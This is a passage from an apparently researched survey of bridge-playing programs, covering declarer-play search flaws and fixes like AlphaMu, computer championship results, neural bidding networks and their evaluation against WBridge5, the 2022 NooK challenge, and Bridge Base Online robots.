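| **Leave the guess until later** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| **Use the other suit** | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The program postpones the guess because the queen's location is known in each sampled deal, so its analysis always gets the later guess right. In the actual game, the declarer will still have to guess at the next turn, with only a 50 percent chance of being right unless useful information turns up first. For the same reason, the program assigns no value to playing a card just to learn about the opponents' hands.

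Cazenave and Ventos point out in *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (2019) that this can also distort bidding. With K J 10 7 of spades opposite A 9 8 6, the program counts four certain tricks, although the declarer can win all four only by guessing correctly which opponent has the queen. The program may therefore bid too high.

Non-locality means that the best play in one position can depend on what the opponents could have done earlier. This example is based on a diagram in Cazenave and Ventos's paper. Three deals are equally likely, and a defender who knows the actual deal can play a low card or a high card. If the defender plays low, the declarer has to choose between plans X and Y. A 1 means that the declarer makes the contract.

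| Defender's card | Declarer's plan | Deal 1 | Deal 2 | Deal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | X | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Low** | Y | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **High** | No choice | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In deals 2 and 3, the defender can always beat the contract by playing high, so a good defender plays low only in deal 1, where plan X makes the contract and plan Y fails. A program that judges the position after the low card by itself will still choose Y, because Y works against a low card in two of the three deals. It will then value the whole line of play at 0 instead of 1/3, so it may reject the line even when it is the declarer's best chance.

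### Repairs to declarer play

Ginsberg's first solution was to calculate exactly which sets of deals a single plan could win. This took about a minute with 32 cards left, and each additional card made it about 100 times slower. For full deals, GIB used an approximation. It went through the sampled deals one at a time and added each to a list if a single plan could still win every deal on the list. It then moved the rejected deals to the front and tried again, looking for a list with a higher total probability.

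The new version solved 163 of the 180 Bridge Master problems, up from 100, and 11 of the 12 par contest problems, up from 5. In matches against the old version, though, it gained only about 0.1 IMPs per deal. Unlike most ordinary deals, composed problems often require combining several chances or finding a rare ending.

AlphaMu (αμ) is a later fix by Cazenave and Ventos. For each line of play, it records a row of 1s and 0s showing which sampled deals the declarer wins. The declarer must make the same choice in all the deals, but the defenders can choose separately in each. AlphaMu keeps every row that no other row equals or beats in all the deals, so that it doesn't settle on one too early.

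In the three-deal example, it keeps both [1 0 0] for plan X and [0 1 1] for plan Y. It then combines each with [1 0 0], the row for the high card, by taking the smaller number for each deal. Plan X gives [1 0 0] and plan Y gives [0 0 0], so it drops Y and correctly values the line at 1/3.

AlphaMu looks ahead only a few of the declarer's moves before using double-dummy analysis. When it looks one move ahead, it is the same as ordinary sampling. Cazenave and Ventos tested it on 500 contracts of three no trumps, chosen because the result was in doubt. With 20 sampled deals, ordinary sampling succeeded 60.2 percent of the time, AlphaMu looking two moves ahead 63.0 percent, and AlphaMu looking three moves ahead 62.0 percent. With 40 sampled deals, the figures were 62.4, 62.4 and 63.2 percent, in the same order. AlphaMu chose a different card than ordinary sampling in only 1 to 3 percent of decisions.

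*Optimizing αμ* (Cazenave, Legras and Ventos, 2021) compared a faster version of AlphaMu with WBridge5, a championship-winning program, as declarer on the same 10,000 deals, all played in seven no trumps. AlphaMu made about one more contract in every 100 than WBridge5 when an ordinary sampling program defended, but about one fewer when WBridge5 defended. WBridge5's author suggested that the program might have done better against itself because it partly models the defenders on itself when it plans its play as declarer.

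Both repairs assume that the defenders can see every card. This makes the calculation manageable, but the declarer can't plan a play that works only because a defender is uncertain.

### The World Computer-Bridge Championship

Before the official championship, computer bridge contests were small. Jack Bridge's *History of the Championship* describes events with only three or four programs and matches of 12 to 16 deals. The ACBL established the World Computer-Bridge Championship in 1996 and held the first one in 1997. It later became a joint venture with the WBF, usually held alongside a major tournament for people. These are the winners of all 23 championships, from the World Computer-Bridge Championship's *History* and, for the later years, from Robot Bridge's *More About the Bots*:

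| Program | Titles | Years |
|---|---|---|
| **Jack** | 10 | 2001–2004, 2006, 2009, 2010, 2012, 2013, 2015 |
| **WBridge5** | 6 | 2005, 2007, 2008, 2016–2018 |
| **GIB** | 2 | 1998, January 2000 |
| **Shark Bridge** | 2 | 2011, 2014 |
| **Bridge Baron** | 1 | 1997 |
| **Meadowlark Bridge** | 1 | Later in 2000 |
| **Micro Bridge** | 1 | 2019 |

A single title is weak evidence that one program was better than another, though Jack's ten titles are much stronger evidence. By Ginsberg's figure, luck gives the margin in a 64-deal final a standard deviation of 44 IMPs, and some finals were much closer than that, including Meadowlark's 2-IMP win in 2000 and Jack's 1-IMP win in 2002.

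Each program played in a team of four identical copies, so each partnership was a form of self-play, and the championship didn't test whether a program could play with an unfamiliar partner. In GIB's two winning years, one computer played both partners' hands, and the organizers trusted the programmers not to let the program look at its partner's cards.

The last official championship took place in San Francisco in 2019. Micro Bridge beat Synrey Bridge by 120 IMPs to 35 in the final, according to the ACBL's *Computer winner*. The official championships have now ended, according to the World Computer-Bridge Championship website. A hobbyist who runs the Robot Bridge website has organized unofficial ones since then, but postponed the 2024 event to 2025. The newer entrants include Ben, a neural-network program.

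GIB and its successors did not overtake the best human players as quickly as Ginsberg had hoped. In 2021, Cazenave and colleagues judged that the best programs still played far below professional level and more like good amateurs. They partly blamed strategy fusion and non-locality. But repairing those flaws had brought only small gains on ordinary deals, so weak bidding and defence were probably a large part of the problem.

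### Why bidding lagged

A declarer controls both of the partnership's hands, so doesn't need to communicate with a partner. The 2022 NooK event also tested declarer play. Bidding depends on what the other players will understand by each bid, and programmers had to write down those meanings by hand. GIB had about 3,000 bidding rules, Meadowlark had about 7,300, and Q-Plus Bridge had 2,500, which took up 40,000 lines of code.

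GIB used its bidding rules to suggest possible bids, then tested them by simulation. For each bid and each sampled deal, it used the rules to predict the rest of the auction and calculated the double-dummy result of the final contract. It chose the bid with the best average result.

This made GIB sensitive to mistakes in the rules. Suppose the rules recommend a foolish response whenever an opponent bids seven diamonds. A program that only follows the rules will rarely be affected, because bids of seven diamonds are rare. GIB, however, will often bid seven diamonds because it predicts a foolish response that real opponents won't make.

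The simulation also led partners to bid too high when the rules were too cautious. Each copy of GIB predicted cautious bids from its partner and bid more aggressively to compensate, but its partner was doing the same. SPARTA, a search method for Hanabi, has a similar problem when two players search independently.

In two bidding contests, GIB beat the average result of a field of experts, by 2 IMPs over 20 deals in 1998 and by 9 over another 20 in 2000. But Ginsberg considered this lucky, because GIB's rules covered most of the situations that came up. In unfamiliar auctions, its bidding became drastically worse. Bidding was still a common weakness of bridge programs two decades later. According to the organizers' report on the 2018 championship, new entrants generally struggled because their programmers had concentrated on card play. Researchers have since trained neural networks to bid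 without written rules.

### Why defence lagged

Defenders, unlike the declarer, have to cooperate through the cards they play. A good defender also tries to make the partner's next decision easy. To do this, a program has to account for what the partner can see and which deals the partner would think possible.

Ginsberg tried having GIB generate further samples from the other players' points of view for each sampled deal. This left time for far fewer deals in the original sample, and GIB's results became slightly worse, by about 0.05 IMPs per deal. He therefore kept the simpler method for defence and expected faster computers to make the extra sampling worthwhile.

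Double-dummy analysis can also lead a defender to give up too soon. On the last deal of the 2018 championship final, both teams bid six clubs. East held the king of hearts, and the declarer held the ace and queen. East could have refused to trump the declarer's spades and left the declarer to guess how to play the hearts. But a double-dummy declarer always guesses correctly, so the analysis showed the contract succeeding whatever East did. At both tables, East trumped a spade and led a heart, which gave the declarer the contract without a guess.

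Synrey Bridge used double-dummy analysis whenever it defended. WBridge5 normally used a method that allowed for hidden cards, but a fault affected it on this deal. After its author fixed the fault, WBridge5 replayed the deal as both declarer and defenders. This time East didn't trump, and the declarer guessed wrong and failed to make the contract.

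## Neural networks that learn to bid at bridge

GIB and its successors relied on thousands of handwritten bidding rules, which often failed in auctions the programmers hadn't foreseen. Since 2016, researchers have trained neural networks to bid without such rules. They simplify the game by ending each deal after the auction. Double-dummy analysis gives how many tricks the declarer would win in the final contract, and the resulting score is the network's reward. The usual test opponent is WBridge5, a free program whose source code is private.

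### Bidding while the opponents pass

In *Automatic Bridge Bidding Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yeh and Lin (2016) began with an easier problem in which the opponents always pass, so the two partners only have to find their own best contract. They generated 140,000 random pairs of hands and trained on 100,000 of them. For each pair, they dealt the other 26 cards to the opponents five times and averaged each contract's double-dummy scores. They trained the network to minimize the difference in IMPs between the contract it reached and the best available one.

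An early bid is hard to evaluate because its worth depends on what the partners bid later. The standard learning method adjusts the estimate for each bid towards the estimate for the next, so errors build up over the auction. Yeh and Lin instead let the network follow its preferred bids to the end of the auction and evaluated the early bid by the loss from the final contract. In auctions of up to four bids, this lowered the average loss from 2.88 to 2.70 IMPs.

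Random experiments caused the same trouble as in Hanabi, since a partner can't interpret a random bid. When the network bid at random a tenth of the time, its average cost was 2.87, compared with 2.76 when it never experimented. The figure of 2.70 came from a rule that favours neglected bids. The network chose the bid with the highest value of:

estimated reward + α√(2 ln T / Tₐ)

Here T is the total number of training examples, Tₐ is the number in which the network chose that bid, and α sets how much it experiments.

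On 20,000 test pairs, WBridge5's contracts fell an average of 3.00 IMPs short of the best contract, about 0.3 IMPs more than the network's. But the test favoured the network because the opponents never bid. WBridge5 bids like a human player, and human systems reserve some opening bids for weak hands to obstruct the opponents, so those bids were wasted. Yeh, Hsieh and Lin later published a journal version under the same title, with a system that could also start from human bidding knowledge.

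### Learning from experts and from scratch

In *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks*, Rong, Qin and An (2019) let both sides bid. One network estimates the probability that the partner holds each card. A second network chooses a call from these probabilities, the player's own hand, the auction so far and the scoring scale.

They didn't estimate the opponents' hands, because those matter much less than the partner's. When they kept one player's hand fixed and varied the partner's, the number of tricks a contract would win usually had a standard deviation above 1.5. When they fixed both partners' hands and varied how the remaining cards were split between the opponents, the standard deviation was usually below 1.

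Rong and colleagues first trained the networks on about a million deals from expert tournaments. The networks then played two million random deals against earlier versions of themselves. Over 10,000 deals, the full system beat a version without the hand-estimating network by 1.09 IMPs per deal. It also beat WBridge5 by 0.25 IMPs per deal, but the researchers had to operate WBridge5 manually and tested only 64 deals.

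In *Simple Is Better* (2019), Gong, Jiang and Tian dropped the expert records and trained a single network entirely by self-play, with double-dummy results as the reward. The network beat WBridge5 by 0.41 IMPs per deal, again over 64 deals.

The same three researchers, then at Facebook AI Research, trained a similar network for a follow-up paper, *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information* (Tian, Gong and Jiang, 2020). They report that it beat Yeh and Lin's network, which they had adapted for auctions with active opponents, by 2.99 IMPs per deal. Training it to predict the partner's hand as well lowered the margin, to 2.53 when they gave that task the most weight. Lockhart and colleagues also found no benefit from such a task. These results suggest that a network with enough practice can learn what it needs from the bids themselves. They don't directly contradict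 Rong and colleagues, whose bidding network received estimates of the partner's hand as an input.

### Changing both partners' bidding at once

As in Hanabi, self-play can leave partners stuck with a poor system, because it usually improves one player's choices while treating the other's as fixed.

Suppose North's hand is equally likely to be strong or weak, and South learns about it only from North's call. If North passes, the auction ends and the partners score 2. If North bids one club, South can stop for a score of 1 or bid game, which scores 10 if North is strong and −10 if North is weak. At first, North always passes, and South would stop after one club. The table shows the partnership's average score if one or both partners change strategy.

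| | South stops after one club | South bids game after one club |
|---|---|---|
| **North always passes** | 2 | 2 |
| **North bids one club when strong** | 1.5 | 6 |

North and South would triple their average score by changing together, but North loses by changing alone, and South gains nothing by changing alone because North never bids one club. Random experiments by North make things worse. If North sometimes bids one club regardless of strength, South averages 0 for bidding game and 1 for stopping, so South learns to stop.

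Joint Policy Search looks for such combined changes. It relies on a formula that splits the effect of a new pair of strategies into separate contributions:

change in average score = Σ P_new(h) × [V_old(h, new action) − V_old(h)]

Here h is a full state of the game, including the hidden cards, and P_new(h) is the probability of reaching it under the new strategies. V_old(h) is the average score from that state under the old strategies. V_old(h, new action) is the average score if the player takes the new action and everyone follows the old strategies afterwards.

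In the example, North holds a strong hand half the time. Bidding one club then scores 1 instead of 2, because South, still using the old strategy, stops. North's change therefore contributes ½ × (1 − 2) = −½. Under the new strategies, South hears one club only when North is strong, so South's change applies half the time too. It raises the score from 1 to 10, which contributes ½ × (10 − 1) = 4½. The total is 4, the difference between the old average of 2 and the new average of 6. A method that rejected North's change because it lowers the average on its own would never find this improvement.

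The search tries each action in one player's situation, moves to a situation the partner could face next, and tries each action there. It adds up the contributions and adopts the best combination of actions if its total is positive. States where nobody changes strategy contribute nothing, so the search doesn't have to re-evaluate the whole game for every combination. In one small bidding game, a round of search took about 20 seconds, compared with 260 seconds for a method that re-evaluated the whole game each time.

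Tian and colleagues proved that the exact version never lowers the average score when all players share the same payoff. It can still miss the best strategy, because it changes only a short chain of decisions at a time. In a two-suit miniature of bridge bidding, it raised the average from 2.60 to 2.74, while the best known score was 2.89. The Bayesian Action Decoder, which had done well in Hanabi, averaged 1.31 in the same game.

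Full bridge has too many states for the exact version, so the researchers used samples. In a small share of training games, the program paused during the auction and tested combinations of a player's call and the partner's next call, with simulated opponents bidding in between. The network then learned from the best combinations. The proof doesn't cover this version, which has opponents and uses only samples.

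The researchers trained on 2.5 million random deals. After 14 days, a network that had used the search in 1 percent of its games beat WBridge5 by 0.63 IMPs per deal over 1,000 deals, with a standard error of 0.22. The self-play network without the search won by 0.29, with the same standard error. If the two tests were independent, the difference is only about one standard error, which is weak evidence that the search helped.

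Tests against ten separately trained self-play networks are more convincing. The best version with joint search beat them by an average of 0.66 IMPs per deal. The margin was 0.37 when the search changed only one partner's call, and 0.27 with further training but no search. Having both partners experiment at random at once made the results worse, so the benefit came from choosing changes that fit together.

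### Starting from WBridge5's own bidding

Lockhart and colleagues at DeepMind wanted a network that could also bid with people. They first trained a network to imitate WBridge5, using a public set of one million deals that WBridge5 had bid using the Standard American Yellow Card. The network predicted 93.9 percent of WBridge5's calls in new deals.

They then improved the network in rounds, using a search adapted from GIB's, with the network in place of the handwritten rules. The network proposes up to four likely calls, and the search tests them by simulation. The search then raises the probability of calls that did well, and the network trains on these new probabilities. The adjustment is:

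new probability ∝ old probability × exp(V / (t√R))

V is the total score of a call over R simulated deals, and t controls the size of the change. The simulation results have more influence as R grows, but the network's earlier tendencies still affect its calls, whereas GIB simply replaced the call its rules suggested. Training in rounds also corrects mistakes like those that caused GIB's errors, because the simulated opponents use the latest network. If the network responds badly to an absurd bid, that situation keeps coming up in training until it learns a better response.

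The researchers trained one version on the assumption that its partner would keep bidding like WBridge5, and another on the assumption that its partner was a copy of itself. They tested both trained versions on 10,000 deals, and both also searched during the test. For the middle column, the agent replaced WBridge5 in one seat at a time while WBridge5 kept the other three. The scores are in IMPs per deal, with standard errors of 0.04 to 0.07.

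| Agent | As WBridge5's partner | As a pair against WBridge5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Trained for a WBridge5-like partner | +0.48 | +0.56 |
| Trained for a copy of itself | +0.12 | +0.85 |

The agent trained with a copy of itself formed the strongest pair with that copy, but it gained much less as WBridge5's partner. It was still a slightly better partner for WBridge5 than a second copy of WBridge5, probably because it had started from the same system and changed gradually.

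One of the researchers, an expert player, then bid 32 deals from every seat with both WBridge5 and the agent trained for a WBridge5-like partner. The expert scored 0.97 IMPs per deal more with the agent, but the standard error was 0.76, so the result could easily be luck. The expert thought the agent followed the Yellow Card system and differed from WBridge5 only in judgement. It competed a little more aggressively and preferred simple auctions that a partner was less likely to misunderstand.

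### How far ahead of WBridge5 the networks are

The largest of these margins, 1.24 IMPs per deal, comes from Kita and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI*. They combined existing methods, training a network first to imitate recorded bidding by WBridge5 and then to improve through self-play with double-dummy rewards. They could not reproduce Gong and colleagues' result by training from scratch, which suggests that the imitation stage matters. *Bridge Bidding via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Belief Monte Carlo Search* describes another agent that beat WBridge5 with a similar combination, plus a search during the auction.

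The table gives standard errors where they are available.

| Study | Training | Test deals | Margin in IMPs per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and Lin | 100,000 random deals | 20,000 (opponents always pass) | +0.31 |
| Rong and colleagues | 1 million expert deals, then self-play | 64 | +0.25 |
| Gong and colleagues | Self-play | 64 | +0.41 ± 0.27 |
| Tian and colleagues | Self-play with joint search | 1,000 | +0.63 ± 0.22 |
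| Lockhart and colleagues | 1 million WBridge5 deals, then search | 10,000 | +0.85 ± 0.05 |
| Kita and colleagues | WBridge5 deals, then self-play | 1,000 | +1.24 ± 0.19 |

The 64-deal results are weak evidence. The spread of results in the tests with 1,000 and 10,000 deals suggests that an average over 64 deals should have a standard error of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 IMPs, so even the 0.27 listed for Gong and colleagues looks too small. Researchers in computer bridge regard an improvement of 0.1 IMPs per deal as significant, but a test of 1,000 deals can't reliably detect one that small.

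The last three margins are clearly above zero, but their order is less certain. Lockhart and colleagues used only the scoring scale with the smallest bonuses and penalties, which probably reduced their margin. For comparison, Tian and colleagues put the difference between a top professional team and an advanced amateur team at about 1.5 IMPs per deal. That figure is for complete games between people, so a network with a margin of 1.24 doesn't necessarily bid almost as well as a professional.

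### Bids that WBridge5 may misread

Some of the networks' points may come from WBridge5 misinterpreting their bids. Networks that learn without human examples can bid very differently from an ordinary bidding system, as the opening bids of two such networks show.

| Opening bid | Standard American Yellow Card | Yeh and Lin's network | Joint Policy Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One club** | 12+ points, 3+ clubs | 11+ points | 10+ points |
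| **One diamond** | 12+ points, 3+ diamonds | 10+ points, 5+ hearts | 8–18 points, at most 3 hearts and 3 spades |
| **One heart** | 12+ points, 5+ hearts | 12+ points, 5+ spades | 4–16 points, 4–6 hearts |
| **One spade** | 12+ points, 5+ spades | 16+ points, balanced | 4–16 points, 4–6 spades |
| **One no trump** | 15–17 points, balanced | 12+ points, 6+ diamonds | 12–17 points, balanced |

Suppose the Joint Policy Search network opens one heart with four hearts and 5 points. An opponent who expects at least five hearts and 12 points will overestimate its hand and may stay out of an auction they should win. In a real match, opponents could ask what the bid meant. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair because WBridge5 follows human conventions and their network doesn't have to.

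Lockhart and colleagues checked how much this mattered for their own agents. In about 20 percent of deals, one partnership never bid, whichever programs were playing. The best agent still gained an average of 0.37 IMPs on these deals, where it couldn't gain by confusing opponents who would pass anyway, so its bidding was better in its own right. The researchers expected smaller gains on such deals, so the drop from 0.85 doesn't show how many of the other points came from exploiting WBridge5. Agents that practised against a fixed imitation of WBridge5 learned to beat the imitation but not WBridge5 itself, which shows how easily a network can learn to exploit one opponent's mistakes.

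### Auctions without card play

Rong and colleagues compared the number of tricks predicted by double-dummy analysis with the number actually taken in about a million expert deals. The two numbers matched in 55 percent of deals and were within one trick of each other in more than 90 percent.

A single trick can still change the result by 10 IMPs. On the lower scoring scale, four spades scores 420 points with ten tricks and loses 50 with nine. Many one-trick errors cancel out over thousands of deals, but some consistently favour the same kind of contract. A network trained on double-dummy results will overvalue contracts that depend on guessing which opponent holds a queen, and the test also overvalues them because it uses double-dummy results too. WBridge5 bids for actual play, in which a player has to guess.

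The simplified game also removes one disadvantage of a precise auction, because a double-dummy defender already sees every hand and learns nothing from the bids. Lockhart and colleagues' expert thought that little, if any, of their agent's advantage came from the differences from real bridge, but based this on only 32 deals. To find out how much these differences matter, researchers would need the same players to play out the contracts each program reached.

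### Partners that are copies

In the full auctions against WBridge5, both seats of a partnership used the same network, so the margins don't show how well a network would bid with a separately trained partner. Self-play scores in Hanabi have the same limitation. Tian and colleagues' test with ten separately trained networks doesn't show this either, because those networks were opponents.

Only Lockhart and colleagues tested agents with a different kind of partner, WBridge5 and the human expert, and those agents had started from the partner's bidding system. Yeh and Lin's network would probably do badly with a Standard American player, who would take its one diamond opening as showing diamonds when it shows hearts.

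### A language model that writes bidding code

In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to write programs for 50 games. The programs do the bidding, not the language model. The model repeatedly edits two kinds of code, and an automated system tests each version and keeps the promising ones. One kind is a search method that has to work in every game. The other is written for a particular game and suggests likely moves, estimates how good a position is and deals possible hidden cards. Automatic checks reject code that uses cards a player shouldn't see.

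In bridge, the game-specific code bid better with the search than without it, but still lost to WBridge5. Some runs produced code that bid too high, and those programs lost by more than a small neural network did with the same search.

This is weak evidence about how well language models could bid. The researchers wanted a search method for games in general and gave each move little computing time in their main tests. A test comparable to the Hanabi test with coding agents would give an agent the notes for a bidding system and pair the program it writes with a partner that uses the same notes.

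## The 2022 NooK challenge and bridge AI since then

The best-known contest between people and a bridge program was a two-day challenge that the French company NukkAI held in Paris in March 2022. Its program, NooK, outscored eight world champions at declarer play. NooK made no bids, whereas the neural networks that learned to bid never had to play out the cards. Jean-Baptiste Fantun, who has won several national bridge titles, and the AI researcher Véronique Ventos founded NukkAI in 2018.

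### The contest in Paris

NooK and the champions played against the same computer defenders rather than each other. Brogan reports in *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players* that each champion played the declarer's hand and the dummy against two of these programs, and NooK then did the same. The programs had won many computer competitions but had been much weaker than champion players.

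Nobody bid. The organizers set every contract at three no trumps, according to a report carried by Pocket.

Comparing results on the same cards removes much of the luck, as in duplicate bridge. The contract and the defenders were also the same for everyone, so nobody could gain from a better auction or weaker opponents, and any difference in score had to come from declarer play. Brogan reported that NukkAI planned to work on bidding next.

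The contest had 800 deals in 80 sets of ten. If the organizers split the deals evenly, each champion played 100. NooK had the higher score in 67 sets, about 84 percent, according to *Bridge to Explainable AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. If NooK and the champions had been equally likely to win each set, the chance of NooK winning at least 67 would have been less than one in a billion.

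NooK finished with a total of 6,147 and the champions with 5,238. Pocket's report gives no unit for these totals, so we can't tell from them how many more contracts NooK made.

*AI-Powered Robot Beats World Bridge Champions* (Hwang, 2022) reports that the champions had 16 world titles between them. One of them, Nevena Senior, said before the challenge that she had never seen a robot better than herself. According to Pocket, she didn't win a single hand. Anna Gulevich came closest to beating NooK and lost her lead on the last deal.

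### How NooK chose its cards

NukkAI did not reveal NooK's full design at the time, so *Bridge to Explainable AI* pieced together a likely version from press reports and the company's research papers:

1. Human experts listed types of situation, based on features such as the number of cards in each suit and the high cards held.
2. For each type, the developers generated deals and had a double-dummy solver play them.
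3. They trained a separate neural network for each type to copy the solver's choices without seeing the hidden cards.
4. During a game, NooK used these networks for the first few tricks, when there were too many possibilities to search.
5. After that, it estimated the probability that each of its cards would win the current trick, and used random samples of the hidden cards to estimate how many tricks it could win later. It chose a card from the two estimates.

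The search may have been a form of AlphaMu, which Ventos helped develop.

NukkAI's own papers give more detail on the logical part. Li, Thépaut and Ventos (2020), in *Reducing incompleteness in the game of Bridge using PLP*, used probabilistic logic programming, which combines written rules with probabilities, to work out what the declarer can learn from the first card. The defender who leads it usually follows rules that the other players know. The declarer can therefore update the probability of each set of cards the defender might hold:

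P(holding | lead) ∝ P(lead | holding) × P(holding)

Suppose a defender's rule is to lead the king from any suit in which they hold both the king and the queen. The defender leads a low card in a suit where the declarer can see neither. Before the lead, 26 cards are hidden from the declarer, so the defender has a 50 percent chance of holding the king and a 24 percent chance of holding both cards. The low lead shows that the defender doesn't hold both. If the declarer ignores everything else the lead reveals, the chance that the defender has the king falls to about 34 percent. The Bayesian Action Decoder makes the same kind of inference from a partner's move in Hanabi.

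Tracking all 26 hidden cards separately would give about 67 million combinations. The researchers considered only the suit of the first card, which leaves 1,024 possible holdings when ten cards in that suit are hidden. Their program updated the probabilities in less than 30 seconds on an ordinary computer. They used five simple rules for leads and left out information from the auction, although they explained how to add it.

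NukkAI had also begun to study bidding before the challenge. *Construction and Elicitation of a Black Box Model* (Ventos, Braun and colleagues, 2020) examines one difficult bidding decision. West opens four spades, which shows a long spade suit and a fairly weak hand. North doubles to show a strong hand, and East passes. South must either pass and try to defeat four spades, or bid and play a contract with North.

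Experts wrote 17 rules describing hands that would open four spades. One rule covers a hand with seven spades, including exactly two of the ace, king, queen and jack, plus one heart, three cards in one of the remaining suits and two in the other. It applies when West's side faces lower penalties than its opponents. The experts wrote three more rules for North's double. Only about one random deal in 7,000 fit both sets of rules.

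The researchers then took 1,000 hands for South and dealt the other cards 1,000 times for each, following the rules. They used double-dummy analysis to find whether passing or bidding scored better on average. They discarded 39 unclear cases, which left 623 hands where passing was better and 338 where bidding was better.

A learning program turned these examples into logical rules. Experts read the rules and wrote a simpler set. The researchers then used the experts' concepts to train a more accurate model. An opponent could read such a model, which would help with bridge's disclosure rules. But this model covers one decision in one auction, and experts had to define what the earlier bids meant.

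### Claims about explanation and computing cost

NukkAI promoted NooK as a "white box", a system whose decisions people can understand. In *Nook*, Ventos describes a program that starts from human expertise written in logic, instead of learning from a huge number of games, and can explain each of its decisions. Stephen Muggleton of Imperial College London called the result a fundamental breakthrough for white-box AI. His research group had developed the approach on which NooK was based, so his assessment wasn't independent.

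The challenge measured scores, not explanations. Thomas Bessis, one of the champions, said the players sometimes didn't understand why the AI was playing better than they were. NooK may still have been able to explain its choices, but winning 67 sets isn't evidence that it could.

If the reconstruction in *Bridge to Explainable AI* is right, there is also a problem in the first few tricks of each deal, when the declarer often has to plan the whole hand. A person could read the list of situations and see which network NooK had selected, but that network's choice of card would be as hard to explain as any other network's.

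The company also claimed that NooK used far less computing. According to the Milken Institute's speaker biography *Jean-Baptiste Fantun*, NooK used 200,000 times fewer resources than Google's Go program AlphaGo, but the biography doesn't explain the calculation. AlphaGo learned to play a complete game, whereas NooK only had to play one kind of contract, and NooK's developers could rely on fast double-dummy solvers. Comparing NooK with other bridge programs that play at the same level would be more useful.

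### What the result established

The challenge had no auction, and a declarer has nobody to communicate with. Several headlines nevertheless announced that AI had beaten world champions at bridge, including those of Hwang's article and The Star's *A next-gen AI has managed to beat several bridge world champions* (2022). An AFP story carried by Nordot also said that bridge requires more communication skills than chess or Go, and that NooK had trained for this purpose.

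Noam Brown, a researcher at Meta and one of the developers of the Hanabi search method SPARTA, objected to the coverage. In *Artificial intelligence keeps beating humans at games*, Vanian (2022) quotes Brown's criticisms that NooK didn't bid, which he called the hardest part, and didn't play with people, who adapt in ways that a fixed program does not. Brown concluded that bridge was still an unsolved challenge for AI, and that credit for beating world champions should go to a team that really did it.

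Both criticisms are correct, but they limit the result in different ways. The lack of a human partner would matter in bidding and defence, which the challenge didn't test, but it makes no difference to declarer play because the declarer controls both hands in an ordinary game too.

The lack of human opponents does affect declarer play. Champions are used to defenders who draw conclusions from each card and can be misled. Gulevich played an unorthodox ten of diamonds at a crucial moment, and it didn't work. If she meant to mislead the defenders, the play might have had a better chance against people. NukkAI could also have practised against the computer defenders beforehand, while the champions may have known little about how they played.

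The result is strong within these limits. NooK was better than eight world-class players at making three no trumps against two particular programs. Tom Townsend, the Telegraph's bridge correspondent, said he would have bet on the humans. By comparison, GIB finished 12th in the 1998 par contest.

Rong and colleagues wrote that players at human world championships differ so little in card play that bidding decides the matches. NooK's large margin suggests that all of these champions could still improve their card play. Their observation also means that NooK won at the part of the game that matters least when champions play each other. Townsend thought that bridge programs were "nowhere near" the level of chess programs once bidding was included.

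### After the challenge

More than two years later, Kita and colleagues wrote in *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* that, to their knowledge, no AI had consistently outperformed top human players at bridge. Searches up to December 2026 found no later match in which a program bid and played complete deals against experts. The lack of such a match isn't evidence that a program built with current methods would lose one.

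NukkAI has moved into other fields. Aleph's investor page, *NukkAI*, describes work on aviation, defence and logistics, using systems that combine symbolic reasoning and machine learning. It also credits the company with the first AI to beat the world champion at bridge, without mentioning the same limits that the headlines left out.

Among the older programs, Micro Bridge is still on sale, but its developer, Tomio Uchida, has retired and expects no more major updates, according to Robot Bridge. Shark Bridge has a version from 2024.

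The general game-playing method that Li and colleagues developed with Gemini lost heavily to WBridge5. It lost by about 1,900 to 2,100 points per deal on average when combined with Gemini's own bridge code, and by more than 5,000 in one run where it kept raising the bidding to contracts it couldn't make. It lost by about 1,250 to 1,400 when combined with a small neural network.

### Robots on Bridge Base Online

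Most of the recent evidence about complete deals comes from Bridge Base Online (BBO), a website where people often play with robot partners. GIB has been its main robot since 2005. The basic version mostly follows rules, and the advanced version also runs simulations when a decision is close.

In January 2024, BBO introduced Ben, a neural-network program that Lorand Dali had started as an open-source project (diana_eva, 2024, *Ben on BBO*). BBO trained its version on hundreds of millions of deals people had played on the site. Big Ben is an improved version.

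Bridge Base Online tests its robots by having them replay tournaments that people have already played. The table shows some results from its *GIB vs Ben vs Humans*. The scores are matchpoint percentages, which depend on how many other players a competitor beats on each deal, so an average player scores 50.

| Tournament | Human players | Advanced GIB | Big Ben | Basic GIB | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
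| **Free Super Sunday** | 17,549 | 61.57 | 60.26 | 57.69 | 56.49 |
| **ACBL Daylong** | 1,130 | 59.03 | 60.46 | 58.13 | 56.81 |
| **Zenith Daylong** | 1,783 | 54.22 | 55.83 | 51.13 | 51.00 |
| **Stars & Platinum (no bidding)** | 644 | 56.58 | 53.26 | 54.73 | 50.00 |

The Zenith event attracts strong players, and the Stars & Platinum event admits only star players and others who have succeeded in top tournaments. Advanced GIB and Big Ben scored above average in both.

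Advanced GIB would have finished 57th of 644 in the event without bidding, but only 541st of 1,783 in the Zenith event. This may be because its bidding is much weaker than its declarer play, but luck could also produce the difference, because BBO ranked the robot's average over many replays against each person's single result. Many ordinary players will be lucky enough to beat a better player's long-run average over the Zenith event's 16 deals, but fewer will over the 48 deals of the Stars & Platinum event.

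These tests also don't measure how the robots would do in a match against experts. In most of BBO's premium games, each person has GIB as a partner and as both opponents. Everyone at the table therefore uses GIB's bidding system, which should help GIB and handicap people who know it less well.

Bridge Base Online's *AI Evolution in the World of Bridge* reported earlier simulations that compared an early version of Ben with Advanced GIB in each part of the game. When both defended the same contract, Ben scored 49.3 percent and GIB 50.8 percent. Ben bid more aggressively, and its side won the auction in 53 percent of deals, compared with 50 percent for GIB. When its side won the auction, Ben generally scored better than GIB.

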